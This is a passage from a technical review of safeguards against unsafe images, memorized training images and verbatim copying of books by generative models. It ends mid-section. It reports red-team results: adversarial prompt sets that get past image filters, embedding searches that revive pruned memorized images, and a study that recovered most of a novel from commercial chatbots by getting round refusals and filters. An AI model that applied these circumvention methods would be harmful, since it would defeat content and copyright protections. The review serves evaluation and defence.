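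Liao and colleagues' main practical advance is estimating the ratio instead of replacing it with closeness to the references. They do this by either training a classifier or updating the ratio during sampling. The weight can then become very large near the region to avoid, although the program may have to cap it to keep sampling stable.

### Results for nudity and other categories

The most extensive tests concern nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model released in 2022. Kim and colleagues built a negation set from 515 images that this model had generated and NudeNet had flagged. They then used three sets of adversarial prompts, written to get past safeguards. Kim, Kim and Park repeated the tests with the same references. The unsafe-output rate is the share of images that NudeNet scored above 0.6:

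| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 |

MMA-Diffusion prompts avoid explicit words, so text-based safeguards struggle with them. On these prompts, the Safe Denoiser alone had a nudity rate of 0.633, close to SAFREE's 0.601, and combining the two did better than either. The example images therefore helped block some cases that the text-based method missed. However, the best combination in the table still produced nudity for more than 40% of prompts.

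With 515 references, the Safe Denoiser added only about 0.02 seconds to the 4.22 seconds that SAFREE needed per image. Image quality on ordinary prompts did not fall, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. FID was 25.3 with SAFREE alone, 22.6 with the Safe Denoiser added and 23.7 with Safety-Guided Flow added.

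The safety figures warrant some caution. NudeNet both selected the references and classified the outputs, at the same threshold, so the methods may have learned to avoid what NudeNet detects. Kil and colleagues found that it can also classify a ruined image as safe, and the FID does not rule this out because it covers only ordinary prompts. The Ring-A-Bell set is small, so the gap between the Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow on it is only 10 failures against 4.

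Newer models started from lower rates. On Ring-A-Bell, the Safe Denoiser reduced the rate for Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, from 0.304 to 0.203. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on safe outputs, then reduced that version's rate from 15.19% to 6.33%. Their nudity safeguard needs more preparation because it requires training two small add-ons to the model, one on safe images and one on unsafe images.

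Kim and colleagues also tested seven categories at once on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 3,000 references chosen at random from images made with unsafe prompts. They report the average probability of inappropriate content according to Q16:

| Category | SAFREE | SAFREE and Safe Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.182 | 0.156 |
| Hate | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Illegal activity | 0.144 | 0.161 |
| Self-harm | 0.183 | 0.153 |
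| Sexual content | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Shocking content | 0.150 | 0.159 |
| Violence | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Average | 0.153 | 0.144 |

When the Safe Denoiser was used with SAFREE, the average improved slightly, but illegal activity and shocking content got worse. Without SAFREE, the Safe Denoiser improved all seven categories and lowered the average from 0.223 to 0.187. It seems to help less when a text-based safeguard has already removed the more obvious cases. An operator who cares about one category should check that category's score as well as the average, because one can get worse while the other improves.

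The method can also damage permitted content, as a test on ImageNet shows. To stop a model from generating Chihuahuas, Kim and colleagues used photographs of the breed as the negation set and the other 999 classes as the retention set. The share of requested Chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero, but its accuracy on the other classes fell from 76% to 14%. With SPELL, accuracy on those classes fell to 1%. The damage may have been unusually severe because guidance in this test ran through the middle of sampling, without the early window used for nudity. Even so, a low rate for the target does not show how much other content was lost.

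### Results for copied works

Kim, Kim and Park tested memorization on Stable Diffusion 2.1, also from 2022. They fine-tuned it on a small subset of ImageNet until it reproduced training images, then used those images as the negation set. Without guidance, 5% of outputs had a similarity to the training images above 0.437. Early guidance lowered this 95th percentile to 0.328. Guidance throughout sampling lowered it slightly further, to 0.317, but the FID was much worse, at 43.1 instead of 32.4.

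This is good evidence that the method makes outputs less like known images. It doesn't show how many copies remain, because a percentile isn't a count of the outputs above a copy threshold. The researchers also had a complete list of the images to protect, which a service wouldn't have unless it had identified every memorized work.

Liao and colleagues tested the worst cases more directly. For each class they tested, they generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures and kept the 600 starting noises whose outputs were closest to training images by SSCD distance. They then reran those noises with guidance away from the training set. This moved the outputs further from the training images. One setting nearly matched a strong version of SPELL on the closest 5% of outputs, with a much better FID on ordinary samples (2.03 against 7.41).

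In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for an image of Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings. The model imitated the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt mentioned neither Munch nor the painting. A text-based safeguard would struggle here because it would have no name to block. With four versions of the painting as the negation set, the style disappeared and Barbie remained.

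The result is a few pictures without measurements, and it concerns a style, which is broader than a single work. It suggests that the method may remove more than copies of its references. That would suit an operator who wants to suppress Munch's style, but not one who only wants to stop reproductions of the painting.

### Results for particular people

There is much less evidence for people. Kim and colleagues include only one real person, Ann Graham Lotz. They used ten images of her from the internet as the negation set and ran a prompt that normally makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a memorized photograph of her. The model instead produced a new image with similar hair colour or clothing. They show the image but do not measure whether people would still recognise her. If people would, the method prevented an item-level harm but not the person-level harm.

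They say that privacy remains difficult partly because researchers lack standard metrics. That is fair, but a rough measurement was possible, since in 2023 Heng and Soh had already used a celebrity detector to score pictures of Brad Pitt. *Safety-Guided Flow* does not measure how well its method suppresses any particular identity either. *Signed Rectified Flow* shows pictures in which its method removes the identity of fictional characters, including Spider-Man, but it shows no real people and gives no scores for the removal.

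A related method does provide measurements. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) estimate at each step how strongly an unwanted concept is present and apply just enough negative guidance to bring the estimate below a threshold. The operator describes the concept in words, so the method needs no negation set. They tested it on nudity, violence, artists' styles and two actors, Brad Pitt and Leonardo DiCaprio.

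The actor test used SDXL, a 2023 model, with 20 prompts per actor, and two vision-language models were asked to identify the person in each picture. Without a safeguard, GPT-4o-mini recognised Pitt in 90% of his pictures and Qwen3-VL in 95%. These figures fell to 0% and 25% with the method, and to 0% and 40% with SAFREE. The two models also gave different results for the damage to pictures of other actors. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on them fell from 93% to 76%, while Qwen3-VL's fell only from 100% to 96%.

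Choi and colleagues show that one text-based procedure can suppress content categories and famous people, at least when the model associates the person with a name. They did not test it on copies of single images. Concept erasure, which also usually starts from a name, can fail on such copies.

### What a set of examples can cover

A single reference image can represent a protected work, but even several hundred images only sample a harmful category. Kim and colleagues found that the unsafe-output rate kept falling as they increased the nudity set from about 200 images to about 500, which suggests that the smaller sets had left gaps. In another test, they used 1,000 photographs of women as the negation set to stop a face generator from producing women, but the share of women fell only from 64% to 56%. The method would do little to suppress an image of a massacre that looks unlike every reference,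 even though the image plainly breaks a rule against gore.

The operator could widen the range of each reference to fill the gaps, but this would also affect similar permitted images, such as surgical photographs. The examples don't show where the boundary lies. If the operator decides to allow gore in news photographs, someone has to choose a new negation set.

More photographs of a person may help the program recognise her in more poses and settings, but they do not show what she has permitted. The theorem assumes that each image is either safe or unsafe, whereas harm to a person also depends on how the image is used. An operator could use the negation set to suppress the actor's likeness, keep a separate record of licences, and switch the guidance off for requests that the record shows are authorised.

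## Preventing copies of particular images

The Safe Denoiser and SPELL need a reference copy of every image they are meant to suppress, but an operator rarely knows which training images a model has memorized. Some safeguards need no references, because a diffusion model behaves unusually while it reproduces a memorized image, and a program can detect this during sampling. Others are intended to remove the image from the model's weights, and researchers have tested concept-erasure tools designed for whole categories for this purpose.

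### Kinds and causes of copying

In verbatim memorization, a model reproduces almost an entire training image. In template memorization, it repeats part of an image in a fixed position and varies the rest from sample to sample. A model with a template of the actor's portrait might always draw the same pose and studio backdrop but change her dress. Local memorization is a broader term for copying any part of a training image, such as a product or a watermark, into an otherwise new picture. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes local memorization as far more common than copying whole images, and notes that a prompt can retrieve an image that had a different caption in the training data.

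Duplicates in the training data are one cause of copying, because each extra copy gives an image more weight in the average that forms the predicted image *D*. Suppose 1,000 different pictures fit the noise equally well, but one of them appears 9,000 times in the training data and the others once each. The repeated picture has about 90% of the weight (9,000 / 9,999), so *D* looks much like it.

Captions can have the same effect. Many training pictures fit the prompt "a woman in a garden", so *D* remains a blend of them for some time. But if the prompt is a long, unusual caption that appeared with only one picture, a network that has overfitted the caption can move toward that picture from the first step. Templates probably arise when many training images differ in only one part. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists memorized prompts such as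 "Foyer painted in WHITE", which suggests a paint catalogue that shows one room in many colours.

The size of the training set also affects how often a model copies images. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models, without captions, on different numbers of tiny pictures and drew 500 samples from each. The model trained on 100 pictures produced 483 copies, the one trained on 500 produced 103, and the one trained on 50,000 produced none. A model trained on 1,000 pictures produced 2 copies, but 24 after three times as much training. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found that when developers fine-tune a model through a small add-on, an add-on with more capacity memorizes more.

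Removing duplicate images before training helps prevent copying, and verbatim copies are much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers did this. Templates are harder to filter out because two catalogue pictures that differ only in wall colour are not exact duplicates.

### The gap between two predictions

Classifier-free guidance already computes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it. The distance between them is

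gap = ‖ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)‖

At the start of sampling, the model's prediction without a prompt corresponds to a blur of everything it can draw. With an ordinary prompt, the prediction corresponds to a blur of the pictures that fit the prompt. A memorized prompt can already produce one sharp picture, so the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large. Wen and colleagues reported this in 2024, and their detector needs neither a reference image nor a search through the training data.

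Guidance multiplies the gap by λ, which pushes harder towards the copy. Lowering λ helps but does not solve the problem. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) reports an average copy-detection score of 0.57 for memorized prompts even at λ = 1, where the program uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt.

The gap is also an imperfect detector. Lian and colleagues compared detectors on 500 ordinary prompts and on 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the ordinary prompts, the gap identified 34% of the memorized prompts in version 1.4 and 21% in version 2.0. A later method, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities peak around an image, identified 83% and 50%. The model may have memorized some of the missed prompts only weakly.

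Detection methods that measure a prompt's effect on the prediction can't be used on models that take no prompts. Mahajan and colleagues instead brighten the noisy input slightly and measure how the predicted image changes. Newly generated regions brighten by about the same amount, but memorized regions hardly change because the network returns the stored content anyway. The method therefore also shows which part of the image is copied. On Stable Diffusion, it can identify memorized prompts after 5 of the 50 sampling steps.

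After detecting a memorized prompt, a program can add random words to it or adjust its embedding until the gap shrinks. Either change can also remove what the user asked for, which more recent methods try to avoid.

### GUARD: repelling and attracting

Zhao and colleagues published GUARD (Guidance Using Attractive-Repulsive Dynamics) in March 2026. At each step, the network makes three predictions: one without the prompt, one with the prompt, and a substitute that uses the same prompt with less attention to suspicious words. The program combines them as

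ε(guided) = ε(no prompt) + *s* × (ε(substitute) − ε(no prompt)) − *r* × (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

The *s* term moves sampling toward the substitute, and the *r* term moves it away from the ordinary prediction, which would lead to the copy. Suppose the predictions for some value are 0.2 without the prompt, 0.9 with it and 0.4 for the substitute. Ordinary guidance with λ = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.1. GUARD with *s* = 7 and *r* = 1 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.9.

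To make the substitute, GUARD uses cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the image. For each patch of the image, the network gives every token in the prompt a weight, and the weights sum to one. The program proceeds as follows:

1. For each token *i*, it finds *M*ᵢ, the largest weight that any patch gives to the token.
2. It calculates *Z*ᵢ = (*M*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of *M* over all tokens.
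3. It flags tokens whose *Z*ᵢ exceeds a threshold, such as 3.
4. It scales down the flagged tokens' raw attention scores before the network converts them into weights, then computes the substitute prediction.

The program repeats this at every sampling step because the spikes can move. They also differ between prompts. In verbatim memorization, the marker that ends the prompt usually receives an unusually large weight, but several other tokens may too. In template memorization, the end marker's weight is no larger than it is for ordinary prompts, which helps explain why an earlier method that always suppressed the end marker did poorly on templates.

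Zhao and colleagues tested only prompts whose images scored above 0.7 without a safeguard. They tuned each method for the lowest copy-detection score it could reach without too large a loss in how well images matched their prompts. The average scores were:

| Safeguard | Version 1.4, verbatim | Version 1.4, template | Version 2.0, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random words added | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
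| Embedding adjusted to shrink the gap | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Starting noise adjusted | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

GUARD nearly eliminated verbatim copying, but its average score for templates in version 1.4 was still above 0.5, the level at which some researchers count an image as memorized. Adjusting the starting noise did slightly better on those templates. In the verbatim test, GUARD also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.346 to 0.266. Generating an image took 11.0 seconds with GUARD, up from 7.6.

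On 200 ordinary prompts, reducing attention to the spikes made no significant difference to the images, but that test did not include the repulsion term. By the formula, if the program flags no tokens, the substitute equals the ordinary prediction and GUARD becomes ordinary guidance with strength *s* − *r*, so it would not stop a new picture of a massacre. Its formula resembles the one Safe Latent Diffusion uses against unsafe content, but GUARD moves away from a copy and has no description of prohibited content.

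### Suppressing a few attention heads

Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues proposed changing only the heads that respond most strongly to a memorized prompt. They give each head a semantic-control score:

score = 1 − cos(*A*(prompt), *A*(no prompt))

*A* lists all the attention weights in the head, and cos is cosine similarity. For example, in a head with only two weights, the score is 0.78 if the weights are (0.9, 0.1) without the prompt and (0.1, 0.9) with it. If they change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), the score is only 0.02.

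For memorized images, a few heads in the first four of the model's 16 cross-attention layers scored far above the rest, while scores for other images were more even. To test whether these heads contributed to the copying, Lian and colleagues weakened three heads at a time in each early layer. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, but weakening the three lowest-scoring heads hardly changed it.

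Their safeguard selects the highest-scoring heads in the first four layers at the first sampling step, three per layer for version 1.4 and four for version 2.0. It then alters their outputs for the rest of sampling. Let *H*(prompt) and *H*(no prompt) be a head's output with and without the prompt. The program computes

*R* = *H*(prompt) − *H*(no prompt)

*P* = [(*H*(prompt) · *R*) / ‖*R*‖²] × *R*

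*H*(new) = *H*(prompt) − β*P*

*R* is the direction in which the prompt moves the output, and *P* is the part of the output that lies along it. The strength β is normally 1, which removes that part completely. For example, if *H*(prompt) is (3, 4) and *H*(no prompt) is (2, 1), then *R* is (1, 3), *P* is (1.5, 4.5) and the new output is (1.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to *R*.

In version 1.4, this lowered the average copy-detection score from 0.512 to 0.158, while the CLIP match with the prompt fell from 0.301 to 0.259. Setting the same heads' outputs to zero reduced copying equally well but lowered the match to 0.248. Applying the safeguard to all 16 layers cut the copy score to 0.069, but the match fell to 0.174, so the images lost much of what the prompts described. These results are not directly comparable with GUARD's, because Lian and colleagues used all 500 prompts from a standard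 test set, many of which produce only weak copies.

### Can a concept-erasure tool remove one image?

GUARD and the head method leave the weights unchanged, so a developer who plans to publish a model has reason to remove memorized images from the model itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested several removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the standard set of 500 memorized prompts and focusing on verbatim copies. For each memorized image, they generated ten pictures and counted the image as retained if any picture had a copy-detection score above 0.7.

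Two of the methods prune the model by setting selected weights to zero. NeMo identifies neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to a memorized prompt, tests their influence on the copy and disables them. Wanda ranks weights in other layers by their size multiplied by the strength of their inputs, then removes those that matter much more for the memorized prompt than for an empty one. With the original prompts, the share of images retained fell from 0.98 to 0.20 after NeMo and to 0.00 after Wanda.

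Kowalczuk and colleagues then ran an automated search for other inputs that would make the altered model reproduce the same images. The search changed the prompt's embedding directly, so the inputs it found did not have to correspond to words. The retained share rose to 0.99 for NeMo and 0.72 for Wanda, which means pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image. As a check, they ran the same search for images the model had not memorized, and it produced no copies. The result is informative only because they limited the search, since a much longer one can make the model reproduce almost any image.

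They also used the search to test methods that retrain the weights:

| Method | Purpose | Share still reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Concept erasure | 0.98 |
| Concept Ablation | Concept erasure | 0.97 |
| SISS | Data-point unlearning | 0.39 |
| Full fine-tuning by Kowalczuk and colleagues | Removing memorized images | 0.02 |

ESD's result equals the share of images that the original model reproduced from its ordinary prompts. ESD can suppress nudity or a painter's style, but it gave essentially no protection against a search for particular images. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that ESD and Concept Ablation fail because they train on one prompt or its variations, while many other inputs lead to the same image.

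SISS aims to remove single images by increasing the network's prediction error on the target image while keeping the error low on a retention set. About two in five images survived, but it still did much better than concept erasure. Its task was easier in one respect, because Kowalczuk and colleagues started again from the original model for each image.

Their own method first uses a pruned model to make substitute pictures with similar content and style. It then repeatedly searches for inputs that still produce a memorized image and trains the whole network to produce the substitutes from them. Training only a small add-on did not work. Including ordinary pictures in training helps preserve quality, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61.

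The 0.02 result is impressive, but the method was trained against the same kind of search used to test it, and a different search might find more copies. The method also requires the developer to know which images the model has memorized. The high figures for pruning and concept erasure probably overstate the risk for a service that accepts only typed prompts, because its users cannot submit arbitrary embeddings. The figures are more relevant to models with published weights.

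### Does memorization sit in a few places?

The title *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* seems to contradict Kowalczuk and colleagues, who argue that memorization is not local. They searched for inputs that produce one memorized image, starting from 100 random points in embedding space. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting inputs remained widely scattered. The network's activations differed about as much between inputs for the same image as between prompts for different images. When they ran Wanda on different inputs for one image, the sets of weights it selected overlapped by less than 60% in most layers.

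The two results are compatible if a few heads carry the signal from a particular caption to an image whose details are spread through the network. Blocking those heads would stop the caption from producing the image without removing the image from the network. Lian and colleagues report that the heads they select contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo selects, which they offer as support for their account. But NeMo failed under the search, so the overlap does not show that the selected heads store the image.

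Lian and colleagues tested their suppression method with captions rather than with such a search. They used the original captions for the pretrained models and the training captions for a version of Stable Diffusion they had fine-tuned to memorize 2,500 images. The method might still resist other inputs better than NeMo did, because it chooses heads separately for each prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also have evidence against relying on a few heads. When they reduced attention to the spikes in only some heads, the score for verbatim copies never fell below about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they reduced it in all heads in the same layers. They chose and altered the heads differently, so this does not refute the November result, which reached 0.12 on verbatim copies at its strongest setting. The number of heads made much less difference for templates.

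### Copies of part of an image

A safeguard can lower the similarity score for a whole picture and still leave a copied object in it. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program that separates the main object from its background in both the generated and the training image. The program compares the whole images first, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, and reports the first comparison that passes a threshold. If none passes, it classifies the generated image as not memorized.

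The comparison measures brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. It tolerates small local changes but could miss a copied object that the model has moved across the picture. Di and colleagues separate the foreground from the background because a copied artwork in the foreground usually matters more than a copied colour scheme in the background. This is a sensible default, though a photographer might disagree if the background was the distinctive part of the work.

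They applied this test to NeMo, Wanda and the method from Wen and colleagues, using the 500 prompts. Most of the methods removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies and many background copies, but foreground copies remained. If the copied foreground is the actor's face, the remaining problem may also be one of personal likeness.

Di and colleagues also found that a single prompt can make a model reproduce several memorized images. When they generated 20 images per prompt, the outputs for one prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. A test that compares each output only with the image the prompt originally captioned would miss most of these copies. They therefore grouped similar prompts and disabled all the neurons that NeMo had selected for any prompt in the group. This raised NeMo's average from 0.74 to 0.83 on a scale they devised, which gives two points when a verbatim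 copy disappears. Wanda scored 0.79, so the gain was small.

### Deleted images can return

Developers who honour removal requests may have to update the same model many times. In September 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* that later deletions can bring back images deleted earlier. They deleted 300 face photographs one after another from a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They counted an image as forgotten if its copy-detection score was below 0.7 immediately after deletion, and as reappearing if the score was 0.7 or higher at the end of the sequence.

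After all 300 deletions, 8% of the images that SISS had initially removed had returned. The rate was 50% for ReTrack and 54% for EraseDiff, two other data-point methods. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, after only 30 deletions, the return rates were 22% for SISS, 7% for ReTrack and 31% for EraseDiff. The images returned without anyone attacking the models or retraining them on the deleted images. The rates also depend on which images the developer deletes. Across three sets of 200 faces, SISS's rate ranged from 5.5% to 20.5%.

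Kim, Lee and colleagues found that a deleted image was more likely to return if, immediately after the deletion, the model could still easily denoise slightly altered versions of it. At each update, their method, LASTING, finds the altered version that is easiest to denoise and targets that instead of the original. Combined with SISS, it reduced reappearance to 3% for the 300 faces and 6% in Stable Diffusion, but took about 16 minutes per face. In Stable Diffusion, ReTrack still had more images forgotten at the end, 93% compared with 88%.

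A developer who checks each image only on the day it is deleted would miss these failures. The developer needs to retest earlier deletions after every update, which requires keeping the images, or at least their embeddings.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, both released in 2022. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts, and that newer models memorize less because developers remove more duplicates from the training data. Researchers were still using the same 500 prompts in November 2026, for example in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*.

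Few of these prompts work on Stable Diffusion 3. Zhao and colleagues found only 39 that produced a copy-detection score above 0.3, and GUARD reduced their average score from 0.337 to 0.168. Lian and colleagues found 32, and their method reduced the average from 0.337 to 0.222. Both methods therefore run on the newer architecture, but the starting scores were well below the usual thresholds for a copy. Di and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other images that different prompts would reproduce.

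Researchers can work around the missing prompts by making a newer model memorize chosen images. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) did this by fine-tuning SDXL on 51 image-caption pairs. These images are known targets for testing a safeguard, but they don't show how much SDXL had memorized before the fine-tuning.

There is some direct evidence of copying in newer models. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found traces of templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5, including a person in a recognisable pose, although the model no longer reproduced the full template. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) extracted near-identical copies of 698 training images from VAR-d30, which builds pictures from tokens much as a language model writes text. It did this by giving the model the beginning of each image and letting it complete the rest. GUARD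 and the head method need changes to work on such a model, because they act on the steps and attention layers of a diffusion network.

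## Preventing copies of particular texts

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to copy a passage without waiting for it to do so. They cannot measure this as directly for image models. Preventing copying is harder, because a language model that is blocked from finishing a sentence word for word can change a comma and continue copying the rest.

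### Measuring extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a book and split them into a prefix and a continuation of 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and calculate the probability that it will produce the exact continuation, *c*₁ to *c*₅₀:

P(continuation) = P(*c*₁ | prefix) × P(*c*₂ | prefix, *c*₁) × … × P(*c*₅₀ | prefix, *c*₁ … *c*₄₉)

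Over 50 tokens, a small difference in each factor has a large effect:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

A model that gives each correct token a 99% chance will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. In ordinary prose, many tokens have several plausible successors, so the chance of reproducing the whole passage is usually far smaller. A program can calculate this chance without repeated sampling by feeding the model the true text once, recording the probability of each token, and multiplying the probabilities together.

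Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check whether chance could explain the results, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained. In one novel from 2025, every continuation had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations.

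Most of the models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Continuations that it had at least a 50% chance of producing covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. A low average across books therefore doesn't rule out extensive memorization of a particular one. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

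A low score for one book may also be due to how the test was run. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For *Harry Potter*, they needed only the first few words to generate a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, by repeatedly searching for the most probable continuation.

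### Near-copies

A test for exact matches misses copies with trivial changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The method cannot check every variant because there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens out of 50. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are within five edits. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss some near-copies.

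Exact matching can miss text that a model is likely to reproduce with small changes. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation and at least a 72% chance of producing a near-copy. In the largest OLMo 2 model, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 2 70B, for which 1,606 *Gatsby* passages passed the 0.1% probability threshold only when near-copies were counted. Of those, 1,289 had no chance of an exact match under the sampling rule. One had a 78% chance of appearing with an extra space after a dash.

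### Copies from commercial systems

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and asked the system to continue, then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered:

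| System | Share of the book | Longest passage (words) | Had to get round refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

The table does not rank the systems by risk, because each row reports a single run and the settings differed. The book is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited what the researchers could extract, but it may have memorized more. Gemini has a filter against reciting copyrighted material and sometimes returned empty responses, but the researchers found ways to reduce these interruptions.

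Further training can undo a model's refusals to reproduce text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books and found that it copied no more than 26 consecutive words. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o and models from two other companies on an ordinary writing task, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

That headline figure needs some care because it counts every matching run of five words or more and combines 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on authors whose books were not in the fine-tuning data, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, which would rarely amount to copying on their own. But runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, and the longest run exceeded 460 words. The refusals had hidden this text but left it in the model, much as pruning blocked the usual captions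 for memorized images.

### Filters on the output

The simplest filter checks each candidate token before it is added to the model's output. It joins the candidate to the preceding nine tokens and looks up the resulting ten-token passage in a list taken from protected works. If the passage is on the list, the filter sets the candidate's probability to zero, and the model generates another token instead. The output therefore cannot contain any ten-token passage on the list.

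The lookup has to be fast because it happens at every token. A Bloom filter makes this possible by storing a large set of passages as a long row of bits. For each passage, several hash functions choose positions in the row, and the program changes those bits to 1. To check a new passage, the program looks at the positions the same functions choose for it. If any bit is 0, the passage is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is, although other passages may have set the same bits.

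The filter needs about 9.6 bits per passage for a false-match rate of 1%. A collection of 200,000 books with 100,000 tokens each contains about 20 billion ten-token passages, so its filter takes up about 24 gigabytes. In a new text of 1,000 tokens, it would wrongly block about ten of the model's choices. This usually does little harm because another word will often work as well. A sorted index, like the one used to detect copied passages, avoids these errors but generally takes more memory.

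The guarantee covers only exact runs of tokens. A model can copy nine tokens, replace the tenth, and repeat this pattern, producing a text that is 90% identical to the original and passes every check. Ippolito and colleagues gave the standard early account of this problem in 2023. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues found substantially more memorized text when they counted near-copies. Blocking shorter passages would catch more near-copies, but it would also block stock phrases that anyone may use.

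The procedure that Ahmed and colleagues used to measure copying could also serve as a looser filter that compares whole outputs. It finds exact runs of words shared with a book, joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards joined passages of fewer than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and keeps those with at least 100 matching words. This filter would still detect copying if a model changed every tenth word, but it would miss a short poem, and the service would have to hold back its answer until there was enough text to compare.

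When a service finds a match, it can withhold the answer, cut the passage or ask a model to rewrite it. Rewriting preserves more of the answer and works well when the passage mainly conveys facts. But a close paraphrase of a poem or a scene from a novel may lower the overlap score while keeping the expression that the law protects. In the German case over song lyrics discussed below, the judges found that the original elements remained recognisable in the chatbot's output, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

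### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

Near access-freeness, which Vyas and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no list of protected works. It takes its name from a feature of copyright law: someone who writes the same text independently, without access to the original, has not copied it. The developer compares the model with a safe model that never saw the work. If the safe model would almost never write a passage, the other model should almost never write it either. For every prompt *x*, the requirement is

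*D*( *p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*(safe)(· | *x*) ) ≤ *K*

*D* measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and the developer chooses *K*, the largest value of *D* allowed. With *K* = 0, the two models must behave identically.

The strength of the guarantee depends on *D*. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a 10% chance, so the whole passage has a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰. If *D* is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities, a budget of 10 allows the other model at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times that chance, which is still negligible. But if *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm over the model's outputs, the same budget allows a chance of up to roughly 9%, because the model could use its entire budget on this passage and match the safe model everywhere else.

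He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, mainly use the averaged measure, but they also limit the budget at each token. Their program mixes a safe model with a more capable, risky one:

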